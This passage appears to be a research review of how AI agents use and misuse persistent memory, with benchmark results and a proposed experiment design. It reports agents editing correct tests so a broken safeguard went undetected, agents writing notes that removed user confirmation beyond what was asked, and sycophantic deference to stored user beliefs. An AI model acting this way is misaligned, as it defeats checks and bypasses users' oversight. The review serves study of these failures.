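Two benchmarks score both good and bad uses of memory. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models sets of stored facts about a user, followed by a question. The model needs these memories for some questions and should ignore them for others.

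| Model | Let an irrelevant memory affect the answer | Deferred to the user's stored beliefs | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

These figures exaggerate the difference between harm and benefit. For the two harmful kinds, a model failed a question if any of three answers was bad, but it answered the helpful questions only once. A 53% failure rate therefore means that between 22% and 53% of the model's answers were bad, and a 97.8% rate means that between 72% and 97.8% were. Pulipaka and colleagues also used a search procedure to find questions that models would fail.

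The last column also measures the opposite failure, in which a model doesn't use a helpful memory. The median model did this only 16.5% of the time, but it used memory in many cases where it shouldn't have. Models that were better at using helpful memories were slightly worse at ignoring the others, though the correlation was weak and Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on two of the three tests.

Filtering didn't reliably separate helpful memories from the others. When the software loaded only memories that closely resembled the question, the average failure rate fell from 50% to 0% for irrelevant memories and from 88% to 14% for stored beliefs, but the rate of missed helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

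Warnings had a similar drawback. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This helped when a memory contradicted the evidence, but reduced the proper use of personal preferences by 13% to 21%. Asking "Are you sure?" reduced it by 22% to 46%. They also tested cases where users had changed their preferences. With one memory system, the small Qwen3-8B model had both the old and the new preference in its context 99% of the time, but answered correctly in only 24% of those cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 73% of the time with the same system. A harmless entry can therefore keep influencing answers after the user has replaced it, at least in a weak model.

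Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, designed a filter to keep constraints and current preferences in uncertain cases but drop beliefs and unverified facts. It reduced failures across four of Xiang's tasks by 6.7 percentage points, but the model missed relevant preferences 7.6 points more often. A second filter, which split entries into smaller pieces, reduced failures by 8.8 points and increased missed preferences by 5.3 points.

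All these tests use stored facts about users. Studies of agents' own commitments are harder to find. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents maintain commitments that the benchmark sets for them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites work on agents that break promises for gain, but it studies promises that rely on an ability the agent lacks. An agent without memory makes such a promise when it says "I'll ask next time."

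### Notes about kindness and rigour

Liang and colleagues came closest to comparing good and bad commitments under one design, because they also studied notes about two qualities people want in an assistant. Some users described a painful event and asked for kindness. Others described a setback, such as a failed exam, and blamed it on people who had reassured them instead of correcting them. Claude models wrote notes after each conversation, and new sessions then judged the user's work.

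| Note | What the new session did | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Sonnet 4.6 missed an error in a maths solution | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| Kindness | Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem, which was the weaker one | 52.5% | 84.0% |
| Rigour | Opus 4.7 found flaws in a sound argument | about 1% | 60.5% |
| Rigour | Opus 4.7 preferred the user's poem, which was the stronger one | 55% | 24% |

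Rigour hardened into a rule more often than kindness did. About 92% of the rigour notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with 48% of the kindness notes. The difference may only reflect what the users talked about, since a complaint about lax feedback, unlike a bereavement, is about judging work.

The design could detect only harm, because every later task lay outside the situation the note was about. If a note about rigour had helped a session catch a real mistake, the results would not have shown it. All the notes also came from users' requests. No study appears to have stored an agent's own harmful and harmless conclusions and compared how well each survives rewriting and contrary evidence. The case for symmetry therefore rests mainly on Kwon's two directions and on the similar ways in which models misuse good and bad notes.

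### A good rule that outlives its reason

A sound rule can also do harm once circumstances change. In another of Liang's experiments, agents repaired out-of-date tests for correct code that they couldn't edit. They wrote notes such as "when a test disagrees, update the test", which was right for that job. In new sessions, they then faced 50 cases where the test was correct and the code contained a broken safeguard. In 82% of runs, Sonnet 5 with notes from ten repair sessions changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with the raw transcripts of the repairs. The procedure became dangerous mainly when the agent had condensed it into a rule.

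The rule about branches could instead last too long. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions across 1,867 projects, in files that people and agents maintain for coding agents. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the older an instruction was, the less likely an edit was to remove it. Chakrabarti attributes this to editors forgetting why an instruction is there and not daring to delete it. Only 0.9% of instructions recorded a reason.

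If hₖ is the chance that the k-th edit removes an instruction, the share left after n edits is:

share left = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If each edit has a constant 10% chance of deleting any given instruction, 12% of instructions are left after 20 edits, and eventually none. If the chance starts at 10% and falls by a fifth with each edit, close to the rate of decline Chakrabarti estimated, about 60% are left after 20 edits and almost all of those stay for good. Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5% of instructions are never deleted individually. Most instructions that did disappear were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of the file, so a good rule may stay indefinitely or be deleted along with most of the file.

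A good commitment kept too long could lead to a bad one. Suppose the project later starts keeping a copy of every deleted branch, but the agent still asks before each deletion, dozens of times a week, until the user snaps, "you don't need to keep asking me". Liang's users said the same thing, and their agents wrote notes that removed the need for confirmation on far more than the chore in question.

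Recording the reason for a rule makes it easier to narrow or drop. If a note reads "ask before deleting branches, because on 3 March I deleted a colleague's unmerged work", a later session can see that the danger has passed, or that the rule applies only to other people's branches. Chakrabarti had models maintain instruction files over 51 rounds, with and without such reasons in comments. The files with comments ended 1.4% larger than necessary and those without ended 211% larger, though both worked equally well. In a small test on files from 11 real projects, a model given reconstructed reasons deleted 17.1% of the instructions, compared with 6.0% when it had no reasons, and agents that used the shorter files followed the projects' requirements more often. Chakrabarti still advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety rules from automatic pruning, since a model may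 wrongly conclude that a reason no longer applies.

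## How to measure whether stored conclusions harden across sessions

Nobody appears to have tested how an agent responds to contrary evidence after storing its own tentative conclusion and rereading it over many sessions. Kumaran's models saw their own answers again only within one conversation, Kwon's agents mostly read false notes that Kwon had planted, and Menon's models inherited whole transcripts. A modest experiment could combine these elements. The main difficulty is choosing what to compare.

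### From the first note to the contrary evidence

A chain here is a series of sessions that share only the agent's notes and a log of events. A simulated software project is a good setting because a program can play the maintainer and control how informative each event is. The project's documentation gives the agent the odds from the earlier example: one maintainer in ten doesn't read outside patches, and such a maintainer is four times as likely as the others to close one within two minutes. A chain then has four stages:

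1. In session 1, the agent submits two patches and the maintainer closes both within two minutes. The odds that this maintainer doesn't read patches rise from 1:9 to 16:9, or 64%. The agent writes its notes as it normally would.
2. In the middle sessions, the agent works on something else, such as the project's tutorials. It loads its notes and may rewrite them, but the maintainer does nothing, so the correct estimate stays at 64%.
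3. In the test session, the maintainer returns a detailed review of a patch.
4. Three more sessions follow without any news of the maintainer, to see whether a conclusion the agent has dropped comes back.

The strength of the review is how many times as likely it is from a maintainer who reads patches as from one who doesn't.

| Strength of the review | Correct odds afterwards | Correct estimate that the maintainer doesn't read patches |
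|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8:9 | 47% |
| 4 | 4:9 | 31% |
| 8 | 2:9 | 18% |
| 16 | 1:9 | 10% |

The experiment needs reviews of several strengths because a very weak one may change no agent's mind and a very strong one may change every agent's, which would make the groups look alike. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer almost every time when it couldn't see its first answer and the opposing adviser's accuracy was above 70%, so they studied the effect of its confidence only at adviser accuracies of 50% to 70%.

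A test for hardening also needs evidence that conflicts. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared a memory that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule with one that simply keeps the latest statement. The two tied on part of LoCoMo, a widely used test of memory for long conversations, because LoCoMo rarely contains unreliable evidence that contradicts earlier statements. The Bayesian memory did better on a test with contradictions, once each observation came with an estimate of its reliability.

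Researchers also have to measure the agent's beliefs without affecting later sessions. If they ask for an estimate in session 3, the agent may write its answer into its notes. The software should therefore put the question to a copy of the session and then delete the copy. Kumaran's team similarly relied on the fact that a model, unlike a person, can be questioned again without remembering its earlier judgement.

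Researchers can also give the copy a new patch to submit and see whether it avoids this maintainer or shortens its explanation. The agent's answers alone can mislead, because stated beliefs and actions can change by different amounts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after ten rounds of debate with another model, and also had them choose actions that implied a position. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% and its actions in 40.0%. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs shifted in the early rounds but actions kept changing in later ones, so a short experiment could miss much of the effect on behaviour.

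### Putting numbers on hardening

Persistence is the rate at which the agent uses its conclusion in a given session:

persistence in session k = (chains whose session k acts on the conclusion) / (all chains)

The rate of short explanations means little without the same rate for agents that have no memory, since some agents would write short explanations anyway. The software should also log which notes it loaded, because an agent doesn't necessarily use every note in its context. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) tested what memory systems return before any model reads it. On average, Mem0 returned 99% of the entries it should have, but only 6% of what it returned was relevant. Flynt's own system got a perfect score, but Flynt also designed the benchmark, so the ranking deserves some caution.

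Amplification is the change in confidence per session while nothing new happens. Log odds suit this better than percentages, because evidence of a given strength always moves the log odds by the same amount. If c₁ is the agent's confidence at the end of session 1 and cₖ its confidence in session k:

amplification = [ln(cₖ / (1 − cₖ)) − ln(c₁ / (1 − c₁))] / (k − 1)

If an agent's confidence in a conclusion rises from 64% in session 1 to 80% in session 6, its odds go from 16:9 to 4:1, a factor of 2.25. Its amplification is ln(2.25) / 5, or about 0.16 per session, when it should be zero. Each rereading has the same effect as evidence 1.18 times as likely if the conclusion were true as if it were false. To track scope in the same way, raters who don't know which group a note came from can score each note from 1 to 4, where 1 is "these two patches", 2 is "this maintainer", 3 is "this project"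 and 4 is "maintainers in general".

Averages can hide amplification, so the spread across chains matters as well. If half the chains become more confident and half less, the mean change may be close to zero even though hardly any agent's confidence stayed the same.

Entrenchment is a difference between two revision rates. A chain counts as a revision if the agent believed the conclusion before the review and no longer does afterwards:

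entrenchment = revision rate for a control claim − revision rate for the agent's own stored claim

The control claim is the same suspicion, held by an agent that has the log but no note. If 33% of control agents revise the claim and 13% of agents with their own note do, entrenchment is 20 percentage points. A negative result would mean that agents give up claims in their own notes more easily than other claims, which is possible given how strongly Kumaran's models reacted to criticism.

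The revision rate mixes up how far an agent moved with where it started. As with the flat note about the maintainer, an agent that starts out too sure can fail to revise even if it updates perfectly. A second measure avoids this:

update ratio = (log odds before the review − log odds after it) / ln(strength of the review)

An update ratio of 1 is correct, a lower ratio means the agent resists the evidence, and a higher one means it overreacts. If agents with their own notes revise their conclusions less often than the control agents but have the same update ratio, the notes made them too confident rather than more resistant to evidence.

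A conclusion can also disappear without being revised. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguish wrong claims that persist as a model rewrites its memory, claims that return after a correction, and claims that drop out although nothing corrected them. They traced these in a single run, so nobody knows how common each one is. They also warn that an update that discards history removes correct facts along with errors. The experiment could measure this loss by planting a few true, unrelated facts in the log and counting how many remain in the notes at the end.

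Correcting one entry may also leave related entries unchanged. Ding and colleagues describe a benchmark on which memory systems scored 3% when a change to one entry required updating the entries that depended on it. An agent might correct "the maintainer doesn't read patches" but leave in place an entry based on it, such as "keep explanations short."

### What to vary, and why

| Factor | Levels | Question it answers |
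|---|---|---|
| Author of the note | The agent itself, another copy of the same model, a different model, a person | Does the agent defend its own notes, or trust any note? |
| Wording | Hedged, flat | Does it resist evidence, or did the note start it off too sure? |
| Message role | Assistant, tool, user, system | Does the note's place in the conversation matter? |
| Content | Benign, harmful | Do good commitments harden as readily as bad ones? |
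| Middle sessions | 1, 5, 20 | Does the effect grow with rereading? |

A new session doesn't remember writing its agent's earlier notes, so it is hard for it to distinguish them from notes by another copy of the model. If two agents with the same weights saw the same two closures, later sessions of one could receive the other's note without being able to tell. When no heading names an author, sessions that receive their own agent's note and sessions that receive the other's should behave alike. Any difference beyond chance would point to a flaw in the set-up, such as a file name that reveals the author. When a heading does name an author, the difference measures the effect of the label. The experiment should therefore vary the stated author separately from the real one, as Chae's team did with selections of story elements.

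Notes by another model or a person will also differ in content. For example, one writer might mention the two minutes and another might not. Raters would have to match the notes on the claim, the hedge and the evidence they mention before anyone could attribute a difference to authorship. An agent may also have good reason to give a person's note more weight, so doing that wouldn't necessarily be a bias.

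The experiment should use several hedges for the wording factor and average over them, because a model can respond differently to different hedges. In Kwon's main test, GPT-4o mini granted 40% of requests when the wording was "rumor has it" that Alice was an admin, but none when it was "a user thinks".

The benign and harmful notes need equally strong evidence. For example, the program could generate the pair "check with the maintainer before reformatting files" and "reformat files without checking", each supported by two equally strong past events. Agents may favour the first because of their training, so each note needs its own comparison with agents that have no memory.

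Earlier benchmarks offer little guidance on how many sessions to run because they span so few. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports that 94% of LoCoMo's questions need evidence from at most two earlier sessions. In LongMemEval and PersonaMem, a fact changes over at most two and three sessions, respectively. Zhang's puzzle notes did no clear harm after one round of rewriting but a good deal after ten, so a two-session experiment could easily find no effect.

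### Control groups

Agents without memory provide a baseline for how often a session treats the maintainer with suspicion. The most important control group gets the log of the two closures in every session but no note. The agents with notes also get this log, as in the message-role experiment, so both groups have the same evidence. Without this control, researchers could mistake reasonable use of past events for hardening.

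Agents in ordinary use often have the note but not the log, so another group should work under the same conditions. Testing this group would show the total harm from storing only a conclusion. The result shouldn't count toward the entrenchment score, because it would reflect the lost evidence as well as any entrenchment.

Researchers can swap notes between agents to test whether an agent's suspicion of a maintainer comes from its note or from its log of past actions. If two agents saw the maintainer close the same patches, swapping their notes after session 1 should change nothing. After 20 sessions, each note may fit only the log of its own agent, which might by then have stopped sending patches to this maintainer. Suspicion that moves with the note comes from the text, while suspicion that stays with the original agent comes from its log. Researchers could also swap notes between agents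 with opposite experiences, so that an agent with a log full of careful reviews receives a suspicious note.

Another group would get its note in a read-only file. If confidence also rises in that group, rereading is enough to cause amplification. If it rises only when the agent can edit the note, rewriting is the cause.

Researchers have to assign agents to groups after session 1, by randomly splitting the agents that wrote a suspicious note. Some agents won't become suspicious, and researchers will want to leave those out. If they left them out of only one group, scenarios that easily provoke suspicion would be more common in that group than in the control group. The old free-choice studies had the same flaw, because participants' choices revealed preferences they already had.

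### How the experiment could mislead

Agents should write their own notes. It would be much easier for researchers to write them, and every agent would then read the same text, but in Khullar's results the bias often disappeared when the model hadn't written the text. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, it separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. Notes by researchers can serve as an extra group.

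A model may notice that it is in a test if, for example, maintainers close patches after exactly two minutes or the documentation lists the odds. Khullar and colleagues suspect that some of their models inferred that the actions they were rating weren't their own. The researchers also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action. That was reasonable for measuring changes in ratings, but here an agent disowning its note is one of the results, so leaving such chains out would bias the comparison.

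To make the test less obvious to the agent, researchers could hide the events among ordinary tasks and measure what the agent does before asking what it thinks. A second version could omit the odds from the documentation. The correct estimate would then be unknown, so the log-only group would have to serve as the standard. At the end, researchers could copy each session, ask the copy what it thought was going on, and delete the copy afterward. They could then check whether agents that mention a test behaved differently. This check is imperfect because the question may suggest the answer.

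Repeated runs add little at temperature 0, because the model picks the most probable token each time. Kwon ran every model this way and explains that the rates are exact fractions of a hand-built set of cases, with no sampling error to estimate. Raising the temperature may not add useful variation either, since Kwon got the same outcome when repeating one test at 0.7. Additional chains therefore need to differ in project, maintainer and kind of patch.

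### How many chains

Sessions in the same chain aren't independent, because each one reads what the last one wrote. If a chain gives m readings with a correlation of ρ between them, n readings are worth only:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If readings from the same chain have a correlation of 0.5, five readings from each of 69 chains (345 in total) contain as much information as 115 independent readings. The revision test happens once per chain, so its sample size is the number of chains.

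To plan that number, researchers need a guess at the size of the effect. Kumaran's rates of 33% and 13%, for answers that Gemma couldn't or could see, are a starting point. The aim is an 80% chance of detecting such a drop (80% power) with a test that would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The number of chains in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

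Here p₁ and p₂ are the two revision rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 0.33 and 0.13 and an average of 0.23, the formula gives (1.166 + 0.487)² / 0.04, or 68.3, so each group needs 69 chains. The unrounded rates, 32.5% and 13.1%, give 73 chains per group.

| Revision rate, control claim | Revision rate, own note | Chains per group |
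|---|---|---|
| 85% | 39% | 17 |
| 33% | 13% | 69 |
| 33% | 23% | 316 |
| 33% | 28% | 1,330 |

The first row uses Gemma's rates when the advice contradicted its answer, which is closer to the planned test. But the agent reads its notes in a new session and usually outside the assistant turn, where the bias is probably weaker, so planning for 17 chains would be risky. If the real effect on notes is half the size of the 20-point example, 69 chains won't be enough.

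The five factors in the table above have 4 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 192 combinations. The same chains can be used to test different factors, so each combination doesn't need its own 69 chains, which would total 13,248. Running two chains per combination gives 384 chains, or 96 per author. That is enough to compare the agent's own notes with each of the other three kinds, which requires 92 chains per author when the 5% significance level is divided among the three comparisons.

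This efficiency is lost if a factor matters only in combination with another. Kumaran's and Khullar's results suggest that models favour their own text mainly in the assistant turn. If there is a 20-point effect in only one of four roles, the average across all four is 5 points, and detecting that takes 1,330 chains per group. It would be better to begin with two separate comparisons of the model's own notes with the log alone, one with the notes in the assistant role and one with the notes as tool results. This takes four groups of 69 chains, or 276 in total. Even at 25 sessions per chain, that is 6,900 sessions, far fewer than the 200,000-plus conversations in Laban's study.

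### What current benchmarks leave out

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a benchmark of changing beliefs, but it follows the user's beliefs rather than the agent's. It contains 2,400 user histories of 10 to 50 sessions on health, politics, personal values and products. At each step, the user's opinion may stay the same, change because of new evidence, contradict an earlier position, or come under conversational pressure without evidence. The model has to estimate the user's current opinion.

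The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of evidence sessions in which the model's estimate changes noticeably, minus the share of pressure-only sessions in which it does. When models could retrieve earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42. The same subtraction would work for an agent's own conclusions.

Myakala and colleagues' Drift Coherence Score is less useful. It is meant to reward models whose estimates stay the same when there is no evidence, but it is calculated as one minus the similarity in direction between the change in the model's estimate and the true change in the user's opinion. If the user's opinion hasn't changed, the similarity is zero and the model gets a perfect score however much its estimate has changed. The conversations are also fixed before the test begins, so a model can't influence the user in them, although Myakala and colleagues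 conclude that models already influence users. Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that their benchmark treats evidence as either present or absent, regardless of its strength.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a later remark makes a memory out of date without contradicting it outright. The best model scored 55.2% on 1,200 questions. An agent may seem entrenched only because it missed the conflict, so the experiment should include both obvious and subtle contradictions. Ding and colleagues point out that the benchmark measures whether the agent knows a value is stale, not whether it avoids acting on it.

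*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to the self-conditioning loop. A model answers three related questions in turn, using a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries, and the software stores each answer as a new entry. On tasks with tools, GPT-4o's share of unsafe responses rose from 81.9% to 91.6% over the three rounds. On plain questions, it rose only from 88.9% to 91.7%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 84.2% to 79.6%. These rates were already high in the first round, which left little room for increases. The questions also differ between rounds, which could account for part of any change.

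In another version, a simulated user praised risky answers and criticised careful ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 73.5% to 94.0% on the tool tasks, compared with 75.9% to 84.3% without feedback. Much of that increase isn't amplification as defined here, because the praise was new, though misleading, evidence.

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Myakala and colleagues | How well a model tracks a user's changing opinions | The agent's own conclusions, the author of a note, graded evidence |
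| Chao and colleagues | Whether a model notices that a memory is out of date | The author of a note, confidence from session to session |
| Xie and colleagues | Unsafe answers as the model's replies enter its memory | The author of a note, graded contrary evidence, chains longer than three rounds |
| Flynt | Which entries a memory system returns | Everything the model does with them |
| Geng and colleagues | A model's stated beliefs and actions before and after a long context | Notes that carry over to a new session |

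The benchmark by Xie and colleagues would need the fewest changes to become the experiment described here. Every model in it started with misleading entries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, rather than with its own conclusions. Each model could instead write its own first entry from ambiguous evidence. The benchmark would also need more rounds, a final round with evidence against the entry, and a group that gets only the log.
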